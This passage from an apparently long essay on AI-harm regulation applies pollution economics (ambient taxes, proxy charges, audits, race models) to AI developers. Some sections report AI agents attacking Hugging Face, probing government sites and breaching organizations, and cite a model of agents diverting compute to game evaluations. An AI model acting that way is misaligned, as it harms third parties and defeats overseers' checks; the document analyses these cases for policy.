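But a small group can also collude. At a tax rate of 4, the three farms together pay 12 for each extra unit of runoff, which is more than any unit earns them. To maximise their joint profit, they would cut runoff to zero, although society is better off with 18. *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* (Millock and Salanié, 2005) shows that cooperating polluters need a much lower rate, 4/3 here. The regulator usually doesn't know whether polluters cooperate, so the paper suggests letting them choose between a low ambient tax and an ordinary tax on their own emissions, which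 requires monitoring. Farms that don't cooperate would each keep 14.4 under the low ambient tax and 18 under the ordinary one, so they would choose to have their runoff monitored.

Firms also have to be able to pay, and to tolerate bills that depend on the weather and their neighbours. A farm that has spent heavily to reduce its runoff may still owe money because the farm upstream hasn't.

The bills may be smaller than they look if the tax rate responds to total emissions. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, models a rate that rises while emissions exceed the target and falls while they are below it. Firms then limit their emissions partly to keep the future rate low. This incentive is stronger under an ambient tax, because each firm pays the rate on everyone's emissions. Suppose the rate rises by 0.01 a year for each unit of runoff above 18, and farms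 discount the future at 5 percent a year. By Karp's formulas, the ambient rate settles at 0.4 and each farm pays 7.2 a year. If the regulator instead taxed each farm on its own metered runoff and adjusted the rate in the same way, each would pay 16.8.

At a discount rate of 10 percent, however, each farm would pay 39.6 under the ambient tax and 20.4 under the metered tax. Developers who expect the next few years to decide who leads the industry are probably more like these impatient farms than like patient ones.

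Segerson and Wu (2006) find that the threat of an ambient tax can be enough to make polluters meet a target voluntarily, so the tax may never have to be collected. There are few real examples. The closest Millock and Salanié found is Florida's Everglades Forever Act, which raises land taxes automatically if farms don't reduce phosphorus by a set amount.

### Laboratory tests

Governments have rarely tried ambient taxes, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer had 156 students play farmers in groups of six. In each round, a student chose how much to produce and whether to pay 150 experimental dollars for a technology that halved pollution. Each unit of pollution did 52 dollars of damage, and a total of 18 units was best for society.

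The students faced four sets of rules. Under the ambient tax, everyone in a group paid 52 for each unit above 18. Under the second policy, everyone instead lost that amount from a subsidy of 400, up to the full 400. The third was the same as the second, except that students who bought the technology kept the full subsidy.

| | Average pollution | Students buying the technology | Share of possible welfare gain |
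|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 34.2 | 3% | 6% |
| Ambient tax | 19.5 | 9% | 75% |
| Loss of subsidy | 19.7 | 7% | 77% |
| Loss of subsidy, with exemption | 20.0 | 50% | 38% |

The cap on losses could have left students with no reason to cut back. If everyone pollutes freely, total pollution is 36 and everyone loses the whole subsidy, and one student who cuts back can't reduce that loss. The groups mostly avoided this outcome, which is encouraging for AI, where losses are also capped because a developer can't pay more than it owns.

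The exemption barely changed pollution but halved the welfare gain, because students bought an expensive technology when producing slightly less would have been cheaper. This is a warning for regulators who would like to excuse developers that adopt some visible safety measure.

Unlike these students, AI developers are not identical. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) compared groups of six equal polluters with groups of three large and three small ones. Equal groups achieved 91 percent of the possible welfare gain and unequal groups 82 percent. Large polluters cut pollution more than they should have and small ones less, so a group could be near its target with the cuts badly divided among its members. Bankruptcies occurred only in the unequal groups. Spraggon warns that a firm might deliberately miss the target to impose costs on competitors.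 A rich AI developer could do this to a poorer one.

Theorists disagree about whether unequal polluters are a problem in principle. Karp finds that the ambient tax divides a given total efficiently, because every firm faces the same charge for an extra unit. Ali, Le Grusse and Rio (2008), in *Tradable Permits Under Threat to Manage Nonpoint Source Pollution*, argue that the tax doesn't reach the target at the lowest cost, because no farm knows how much the others should cut. In their model, the regulator doesn't know the farms' costs, so it sets a rate high enough to force everyone to comply. The farms must then work out how to share the target among themselves, which they wouldn't have to do if the rate equalled the harm per unit.

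Another difference between the laboratory and the AI industry is that AI developers can talk to each other. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that emissions came close to the social optimum when participants couldn't communicate.

### Which AI harms a regulator can add up

An ambient tax on AI harm would give developers the right incentive to do effective safety work, even though the regulator couldn't see that work. Every developer would pay the full dollar value of the industry's harm, so a developer that reduced its harm intensity by 1 would save q_i, which is exactly what everyone else would gain.

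But the regulator must be able to measure the total harm, and Faivre and Cen find problems with measuring every AI harm they consider. It is hard to tell whether AI has displaced workers or made them more productive. The damage from misinformation is spread thinly over many people and decisions. A loss of privacy may stay hidden until someone misuses the data. Even exact meter readings of water use don't measure the harm, because a gallon used in a dry region does more harm than one used in a wet region.

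The ambient tax was designed for harms that can be measured in total but not traced to their sources. Few AI harms fit. Electricity meters can show which data centers are straining a grid, so a regulator could charge each one directly. Fraud committed with AI models is closer to farm runoff, since victims may report their losses without knowing which model the criminal used. But the total losses would include fraud committed without AI or with models from developers outside the regulator's reach, and the taxed developers would have to pay for that too.

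### Incidents in 2026

Harm from cyberattacks by developers' own AI agents can become visible late. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. For those four days, the public knew about the harm but not its source.

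Other incidents took longer to come out. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, from tests dating back to April. A regulator adding up the harm at the end of June would have missed any breach that had already happened. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

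In these cases the developer could eventually be identified, which weakens the argument for charging everyone. But the regulator doesn't know how many incidents nobody has found or reported. With farms it has the opposite problem, because it knows the total but not each farm's share.

A regulator would also have to decide what to count. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). It could count the attack as one incident or 700, and neither number measures the damage in dollars.

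Charging for reported incidents would discourage reporting. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year, and one detects and reports 80 of them while the other reports 10. If the second improves its monitoring and reports 50, the industry's total rises from 90 to 130, although the number of actual incidents hasn't changed. Under an ambient tax, both developers would pay for the extra reports, so each would have a reason not to report even the other's incidents.

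### A catastrophe that happens once

Waiting to observe harm makes no sense if the first harm is a catastrophe that destroys the industry or more. The regulator would see zero harm every year until then. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 percent if the annual risk were 1 percent, and 82 percent if it were 2 percent, so the regulator could hardly tell from ten such years which risk it faced. After the catastrophe, the regulator and the developers it would charge might no longer exist.

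A regulator could count near misses, meaning incidents that could have turned into a catastrophe but didn't. These happen more often than catastrophes, so their number can at least show a trend. But it is hard to work out how likely a near miss was to become a catastrophe. Suppose there are 40 near misses one year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one, and 20 the next year, each with a 1 in 250 chance because the models are more capable. The risk has doubled from about 4 to 8 percent even though the count has halved. Developers might also focus on preventing the incidents that the regulator counts and neglect other dangers.

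Another reply is to make developers legally liable for the harm they cause. This works for moderate harms that a court can trace to a developer. In the first section's example, a catastrophe would cost a developer its entire value of $500 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. Liability would add nothing to the developer's incentives, because it would already have lost everything in the catastrophe. Even if the company survived intact, a court could recover at most 5 percent of what others had lost.

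Insurance could make the developer pay for expected harm in advance. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in outside harm, full cover would cost at least $10 billion, the expected harm that the developer ought to take into account. No developer would buy this cover voluntarily, because it would cover losses that the developer could never be made to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore proposes an insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. Ideally, a few major developers would share a specialised insurer that they owned jointly, and none could use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, though he says that it didn't fund the research.

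Insurance can also make developers less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurers can more than offset this by setting premiums according to each developer's risk, monitoring its behaviour and refusing cover to those that don't meet safety standards. The bigger problem is that the loss could far exceed the required cover. If the law required only $50 billion of cover, the premium for a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be about $50 million, or half a percent of the expected harm. The premium would be the same for a $50 billion catastrophe.

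If insurers covered all outside harm and estimated the risks well, the sum of their premiums would be close to the expected harm across the industry, which is the number the regulator wants. But to set those premiums, they would first have to inspect every developer.

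## Unequal developers and the case for firm-level data

Two developers with the same compute can do very different amounts of harm, so insurers would have to inspect each one. A regulator might conclude that it needs firm-level information. The earlier three-developer Cournot market, with outputs of 3, 2 and 1, shows what the regulator could miss by relying on totals.

| | Largest developer least harmful | Largest developer most harmful | Three equal developers |
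|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Harm intensities | 0.5, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 3 |
| Total compute | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| HHI | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Average harm intensity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Market surplus | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Outside harm | 6.5 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Social welfare | 25.5 | 20.5 | 21 |

The first two markets have the same total compute, HHI and average harm intensity, but their welfare differs by 5, which is enough to change a ranking. A market of unequal developers has higher welfare than the market of equal ones if its largest developer is the least harmful, and lower welfare if its largest developer is the most harmful.

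The missing number is the covariance between size and harm intensity, which is positive when larger developers tend to do more harm per unit. Total harm is

harm = Q × (average e_i) + N × covariance(q_i, e_i).

The first term is 6 × 1.5 = 9 in all three markets. The second is −2.5 in the first market, +2.5 in the second and zero in the third, where all developers are the same size and so size can't covary with anything.

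HHI is still useful because it measures how unequal the developers are in size, which limits how large the covariance can be. If the regulator also knew how widely harm intensities varied, but not which developer had which intensity, it could calculate that harm in the first two markets was between about 6.4 and 11.6.

The covariance could have either sign for AI developers. Large developers can afford more safety work, but they also tend to have the most capable models, which can do the most damage. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is bigger.

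### Setting a single charge

A regulator needs different information to judge a tax. The earlier tax of 1 cuts every developer's output by 0.25, which avoids harm of 0.25 × 4.5, or about 1.1, whether the largest developer is the most harmful or the least. The tax also reduces market surplus by 1.8, more than the harm it avoids, so it lowers welfare in both cases. The regulator can work this out from the average harm intensity alone.

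This works because all three developers respond equally to the tax. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, studies what to do when responses differ. He considers congested facilities whose users do different amounts of harm but all pay the same price. If demand depends only on price, the best price exceeds the cost of production by an average of the users' harms, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to price.

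Suppose two developers sell at cost and have harm intensities of 1 and 3. For each increase of 1 in the charge, the less harmful developer cuts its compute by 3 units and the more harmful one by 1. Of every four units cut, three would have done harm of 1 and one would have done harm of 3, so the average harm avoided per unit is 1.5. That is the best single charge, although the simple average of the two intensities is 2. If the responses were swapped, the best charge would be 2.5.

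With straight-line responses, the welfare gains compared with no charge are as follows.

| | Less harmful developer responds more | More harmful developer responds more |
|---|---|---|
| Single charge of 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Best single charge (1.5 or 2.5) | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Separate charges of 1 and 3 | 6 | 14 |

A regulator that knew only the simple average would get two thirds of the possible gain in the first case and 86 percent in the second. Learning how strongly each developer responds would improve the single charge a little, but in both cases charging each developer separately would help more.

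Diamond finds that the rule changes if demand also depends on congestion. The charge should then usually be lower if the most harmful users care little about price and a lot about congestion. For example, a charge on data centers' electricity might drive out developers with little money, and richer, more harmful developers might then use the freed capacity.

A regulator that doesn't know who does the harm could also choose a policy that works tolerably well in the worst case. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that knows buyers' demand and the average harm per unit, but not how harm varies with demand. The regulator may use any schedule of prices based on how much each person buys, and its best policy by this standard is a ceiling on each buyer's quantity. A tax works worst when the keenest buyers do most of the harm, because they pay it and keep buying, whereas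 a ceiling limits how much they can buy.

Knowing the direction of the relationship can be enough to change this answer. Kang shows that when a product benefits others, a uniform subsidy is best if the keenest buyers are known to do the most good per unit. By the same logic, a uniform tax would be best for a harmful product if the keenest buyers were known to do less harm per unit. So a regulator might need to know only the sign of a covariance. But the model assumes many buyers, each too small to affect total harm, which is very different from a few AI developers racing one another.

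### How good a proxy is

A regulator may be unable to charge each developer for its own harm, but it could base the charge on something it can observe, such as size. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show how to measure the resulting loss in welfare. They regress each product's true harm per unit on the variable that the policy uses. Under their assumptions, the best charge equals the harm that the regression predicts, and the welfare loss is proportional to the sum of the squared errors.

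They also give a precise meaning to R², the share of the variation in harm that the regression explains. Suppose four developers sell at cost and each cuts its compute by one unit for each unit of tax. The two large developers have harm intensities of 1 and 3, and the two small ones have intensities of 3 and 5.

| Policy | Welfare gain compared with no charge |
|---|---|
| Everyone pays 3 | 18 |
| Large developers pay 2, small ones pay 4 | 20 |
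| Each developer pays for its own harm | 22 |

Size explains half of the variation in harm intensity (R² = 0.5), so the charge based on size achieves half of the extra gain from replacing a single charge with perfectly tailored ones, or 2 out of 4. R² measures the share of this extra gain, not of the total gain. The single charge has an R² of zero but still achieves 82 percent of the total gain.

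The interpretation assumes that the harm per unit of each product stays the same when taxes change and that demand is linear in taxes. It also assumes that the errors in the charges are unrelated to how strongly products respond to their own prices, and that these errors are not systematically more similar between close substitutes than between other pairs of products. If only the condition on own-price responses fails, the regulator can use a regression that gives more weight to products that respond more strongly, much as in Diamond's rule.

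If close substitutes do have similar errors, R² may understate how well the policy works. When the policy undercharges two rival coding models by the same amount, the error gives customers no reason to switch between them, so it does less damage.

Jacobsen and colleagues apply the method to real products, with mixed results. American fuel-economy rules treat two cars with the same rating identically, even if one model typically lasts many more miles. R² is only 0.29 in the main car example, so these rules lose most of the extra gain. By contrast, regulating cars with an older, less accurate fuel-economy test still achieves more than 95 percent of it. Small random errors in a measure may therefore matter much less than leaving out something that varies a lot between products. For AI, safety quality could easily be such an omission.

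A regulator of AI developers can't run this regression today because it can't observe the harm intensities the regression requires. For cars, the economists could use data on how far vehicles had been driven. The theory also assumes perfect competition, and Jacobsen and colleagues warn that it would need changes for firms with market power, whose markups generally shift in response to policy.

### Helping one developer

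Firm-level information can be hard to use even when the regulator has it. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a regulator can lower the price of compute for one developer instead of for everyone. If the prize for winning is fixed and better performance has no value of its own, a big enough discount brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the favoured developer can devote its cheap compute to safety and its rivals can hardly compete. But a smaller discount can make disaster more likely.

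Which developer should get a moderate discount depends on how the two developers differ, how risks combine, and θ, which measures how much safety is lost as performance improves.

| Difference between the developers | Safer choice if either can cause a disaster | Safer choice if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at turning compute into performance | The less productive one if θ is low, the more productive one if θ is high enough | The more productive one, unless θ is below −1 |
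| One believes that safety is much harder to achieve | No general rule | The one that believes this |
| One expects to lose more from a disaster | The other one if θ is low; otherwise it depends | Similar, with an exception when θ is near zero |

The first row depends on how a bigger gap between the developers affects them. If θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, but a bigger gap leads the weaker one to invest less in it. If θ is high, neither wants to invest much, and a bigger gap relieves some of the pressure on the stronger one. In Jensen and colleagues' illustration of this case, one developer is twice as productive and the discount halves the price of compute. When θ is very high, giving no one a discount is safest.

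The last row often favours the less cautious developer, which is surprising. That developer reacts more strongly to competition, so it cuts safety more when it falls behind. Giving it an advantage reduces this temptation, and its cautious rival gives up less safety in response. A regulator could therefore help the wrong developer even if it knew exactly how cautious each one was.

### One charge for two sectors

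A uniform policy can also raise welfare even when it has the wrong effect on part of the industry. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, AI agents divert some of firms' computing capacity to tasks such as gaming an evaluation, and the more they divert, the higher the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy.

Each investor adds capacity until the cost of another unit equals its private return. If all of them then add a little more, welfare changes through three effects that no investor takes into account:

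- Prices change. When there is only one sector, more capacity raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads AI agents to divert more.
- The agents' incentives change. A higher chance of a common loss lowers the expected profit from useful work, but not the reward from diversion.
- The chance of the loss itself changes.

With one sector, all three effects reduce welfare as long as the feedback between diversion and risk isn't too strong, so a small cut in everyone's capacity helps. With two sectors, the effects can have opposite signs. In the paper's example, if makers of consumer devices expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the agents in software firms do more useful work. This gain can outweigh the extra diversion among device makers.

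In the paper's numerical example, agents divert about 61 percent of capacity in sector 1 and 0.25 percent in sector 2. At the margin, cutting a unit of capacity from sector 1 raises welfare by 0.066, while cutting one from sector 2 lowers it by 0.011. The table gives the effects per unit of a very small charge on capacity.

| Charge on | Capacity in sector 1 | Capacity in sector 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
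| Sector 1 | −0.440 | +0.019 | +0.029 |
| Sector 2 | +0.021 | −0.484 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | +0.022 |

The common charge cuts both sectors by similar amounts, so the gain of about 0.028 from shrinking sector 1 outweighs the loss of about 0.005 from shrinking sector 2. The common charge achieves roughly three quarters of what a charge on sector 1 alone would, and nobody has to know which sector is which. A small common charge also raised welfare in all 27 parameter settings tested in the paper.

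Total diversion is a less reliable guide. If diversion in sector 2 is ten times as dangerous as in sector 1, a small expansion of sector 2 lowers total diversion but makes the common loss more likely. Welfare still rises, because the extra production is worth more than the extra risk and the cost of the new capacity.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should apply to large developers as companies, instead of to particular models or uses of AI. They suggest that "aggregate" spending, meaning one company's total, could trigger the rules. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current year.

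They think a company's spending changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to update a trigger based on spending less often than one based on computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, but they think it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

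Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from spies, or let an employee sabotage its security. It might also have one model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. The two could be more dangerous together than either is alone, and adding up the risks of individual models would then understate the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

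Developers could try to avoid the trigger by splitting spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such tricks to be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

In the three-developer example, a trigger that covered only the largest developer would cover 23 percent of the harm if that developer were the least harmful, and 78 percent if it were the most harmful. Choosing whom to regulate by size therefore relies on an assumption about the sign of the covariance between size and harmfulness.

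The rules could range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one disclosure rule under which developers would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, as well as their tests and precautions. Regulators would not have to decide what counts as a new model.

Some laws already require information from individual developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask for documents that include the compute and energy used to train a general-purpose model, and can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough. California's SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries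 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which will also require incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. A regulator can use these laws to get part of q_i and a record of some harms, but not e_i.

### What the extra detail costs

Defenders of totals can reply that firm-level data cost more to collect and are easier to dispute. The first point is weaker for AI than for most industries. If a regulator calculates total compute by adding up the reports of ten developers, it already has each developer's compute. Using totals saves money only when the regulator can measure them from outside, for example from chip sales. Measuring how much harm each developer does per unit is the expensive part, and a regulator that relies on totals still needs the average harm per unit.

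The method of Jacobsen and colleagues puts an upper limit on the value of firm-level data. In the four-developer example, replacing a single charge with tailored ones gains 4, so the single charge is better if inspecting the developers costs more than that.

Disputes are a bigger problem. A developer assessed at 5 per unit instead of 3 pays 2 more on every unit, so it has a strong reason to challenge the estimate. Developers can also challenge a single charge that applies to all of them, but a developer that gets it reduced saves its rivals money too. Quantity limits may be even easier to enforce, and Kang cites earlier research arguing that they make violations easier to detect.

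Bad estimates can make tailored charges worse than a single one. If the regulator's estimates in the four-developer example are right on average but have random errors, tailored charges do worse than a single charge of 3 once the standard deviation of the errors exceeds about 1.4, which is the standard deviation of the harm intensities themselves. The regulator could reduce this problem by moving each charge only part of the way from the average towards the estimate for that developer. But for catastrophes, where forecasts for the whole industry range from 5 to 75 percent, it might have to keep every charge close to the average.

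These calculations treat each developer's harm intensity as fixed, so they leave out one benefit of firm-level data. A tailored charge would fall when a developer made its models safer, whereas a single charge on compute would not. A developer with 10 units of compute, for example, would save 10 under the tailored charge by reducing its harm intensity from 5 to 4, if the regulator could detect the reduction.

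## Safety quality that spending does not reveal

A regulator would struggle to detect that reduction, because it can see what a developer reports spending on safety but not what the money achieves. Suppose the safety work of three developers adds up to one common defence, and the chance of a catastrophe is

exp(−(a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + a_3 s_3)),

where s_i is developer i's safety spending and a_i is its safety quality. The three qualities are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

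| Spending by developers 1, 2 and 3 | Total spending | Sum of a_i s_i | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5, 5 | 30 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 5, 5, 20 | 30 | 0.95 | 39% |

A regulator that knew only total spending, and that qualities ranged from 0.01 to 0.10, could say only that the chance of catastrophe was between 5 and 74 percent. That chance can rise even when total spending rises. If the developers in the top row switched to spending 10, 5 and 25, the total would rise from 30 to 40, and the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 22 percent.

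The regulator can say more about the effect of a policy. If a rule makes every developer spend 1 more, the sum rises by 0.16 and the chance falls by about 15 percent of its previous level, regardless of how much each developer was spending before. But that is a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the top row and 5.7 in the bottom row, so the regulator still couldn't tell whether a costly rule was worthwhile.

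These calculations treat quality as fixed, but it may fall once the regulator starts to reward spending.

### Rewarding the visible task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

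Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best reward for a unit of the visible task is then

B_1 − B_2 × d,

where B_1 is the value of one more unit of visible work, B_2 is the value of one more unit of hidden work, and d is how much hidden work falls when visible work rises by one unit. (If the measure is noisy, the best reward is closer to zero, because it makes the worker's pay risky.)

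For an AI developer, visible work might be running a standard safety test, and hidden work might be searching for failures that no test covers. If a unit of visible work is worth 1, a unit of hidden work is worth 3, and each unit of visible work displaces 0.2 units of hidden work, the best reward for visible work is 0.4 a unit. If it displaces 0.5, the best reward is −0.5, so the regulator should discourage the tests even though they are useful. The displacement could also be negative, if running tests makes the hidden work easier. At −0.2, the regulator should pay 1.6, more than the tests are worth in themselves.

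The formula assumes that people do some hidden work without extra pay. That seems reasonable for developers, who would lose a lot in a catastrophe.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor whose attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail. A bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put every hour into speed, so the homeowner should offer no bonus, even though the completion date is easy to check.

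Developers can respond to rewards for safety spending more cheaply by relabelling other work as safety work. Suppose a single developer spends 10 on safety at a quality of 0.10, and a new rule requires it to spend 20. It complies by reclassifying 10 of its capability research spending as safety spending. Its real safety work hasn't changed, so the chance of catastrophe is still 37 percent, but a regulator that assumed quality was still 0.10 would calculate 14 percent.

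Tests that are easy to pass can do more damage than relabelling, because they can draw people away from real safety work. If researchers stop looking for unknown failures and train the model to pass known tests, its scores will improve while its safety gets worse.

An employer can pay for the visible task, but it can also encourage hidden work by restricting whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these restrictions should be tightest when the main job is hard to measure. Hidden safety work competes with capability research, which the market already rewards, so a limit on capability research might improve safety quality more than a subsidy for safety spending would.

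They also recommend giving measurable tasks to one worker and unmeasurable ones to another. For example, a public institute with a fixed budget could search for unknown failures while developers earn rewards for passing known tests.

### Token compliance

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) distinguish the safety work that others can see from the work that prevents harm. In their model, a developer sells an AI system to a business customer, which buys only if the system meets a minimum standard of documentation and openness to inspection. The developer also chooses how much real mitigation to do. If the system causes harm and someone finds evidence, the developer pays a penalty.

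More openness makes evidence easier to find, so the developer provides exactly the minimum. The customer can look for evidence too, but has less reason to if switching suppliers is expensive. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm without mitigation is 60 percent, and society would be best off if the developer reduced it to zero.

| | Openness | Real mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
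| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.20 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.20 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0% |

A regulator that looked only at openness would see the same figure in all three cases. When switching is hard and there are no audits, evidence turns up for only about 21 percent of harms. The penalty in the example equals the harm, so the developer expects to pay for about a fifth of the harm it does and has little reason to prevent the rest.

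Independent audits raise the expected penalty without relying on customers to be vigilant or developers to be open. The paper adds an index of audit strength to the chance of finding evidence. A strength of 0.42 is enough to eliminate the harm, however hard switching is. By the same formulas, a strength of 0.2 would cut the chance of harm from 37 to about 19 percent when switching is hard. Customers would check less because there would be less harm to find, but this would offset only a small part of the gain.

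However, audits don't achieve much without penalties. If the penalty were a tenth as large, the audit strength needed to eliminate the harm would rise from 0.42 to 5.8. A strength of 5.8 is impossible if strength means the probability that an audit finds evidence.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to race. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can become a token exercise, because auditors and the companies they audit both benefit from appearing rigorous. As evidence of token compliance, they cite research finding that AI companies only partly kept their voluntary commitments to the White House, which is consistent with their theory but also with simple neglect.

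### What auditors can find out

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and annual audits start in 2028. They will apply to developers that exceed the compute and revenue thresholds California uses for its strictest duties.

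The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they copy. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings.

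But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The law requires developers to follow a safety framework they write themselves, including the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous. An audit could therefore catch a developer that skipped the tests it had promised to run, but a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The audit wouldn't necessarily reveal whether safety quality was 0.10 or 0.01.

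The penalties are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Each later violation costs at most $3 million.

California has concentrated on the auditors. In September 2026, its governor signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Under a pre-signing version of AB 1405 summarised by CalMatters, a state agency could investigate violations, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General. An earlier version covered only audits that another state law already requires, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. If the final law kept that definition, it could improve audits but wouldn't require any new ones.

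A regulator might learn little from the outside auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, since their results can stay private.

Evaluators embedded in a company could learn more than an annual auditor because they could repeat the developer's tests, see how staff choose them and look at results the developer decided not to report. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research arguing that outsiders can't audit a model rigorously just by sending it queries, and that they also need its training data, its test records and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. However, embedded evaluators might hesitate to criticise a company that could end their access.

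Auditors also need a reason to do the job well. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a system in which AI companies must hire private regulators licensed by the government. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to cut corners. Suppose good oversight costs a regulator 1 more per company than poor oversight, which catches nobody, and the government pays a bounty of 4 for each unsafe company caught. A good regulator may deter every company from cutting corners, in which case it earns no bounties and loses 1 per company, while a poor regulator loses nothing.

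Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 4, the good regulator would earn 3. A poor one whose companies acted unsafely would earn 2 on average if the government discovered half of what it missed. California could use its registry similarly by removing auditors for careless work. But a government might not discover that an auditor had missed a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happened.

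### Publishing what developers can do

The results of audits and evaluations can also change how developers behave towards one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the competitor with the highest capability minus safety always wins. They study two countries rather than companies, and they add luck. A competitor's chance of winning is

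1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in capability minus safety, and m is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 2, and an 88 percent chance if m is 20.

The danger depends on what the competitors know:

- **Capabilities are unknown.** Neither competitor knows even its own capability, so neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. This is always at least as safe as when capabilities are private.
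- **Capabilities are private.** Each competitor knows only its own capability. Strong competitors can afford to be careful, while weak ones take more risks.
- **Capabilities are public.** Competitors that are far apart have less reason to cut corners, but those that are close together may drastically reduce safety.

In the public case, suppose the competitors' enmity is 0.9, meaning each considers a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster. If they know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2 ÷ (0.9m), up to a maximum of 1. When m is 6, safety is 0.37 and the chance of disaster is 63 percent. When m is 3, the chance falls to 26 percent. If m is 6 and the capability gap is 1, the stronger competitor chooses full safety. The weaker one chooses about 0.3 but wins only about 15 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 10 percent.

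Making capabilities public therefore helps some pairs of competitors and harms others. In the paper's main example, it raises average risk if m is above about 6 and lowers it if m is below. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and low when it is unclear which approach will work.

Four historical cases illustrate the model. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was behind in a close race. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy can also make a country race against an imaginary lead. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 the United States had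 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap has only one case, so the cases show how the model might work but do not test it.

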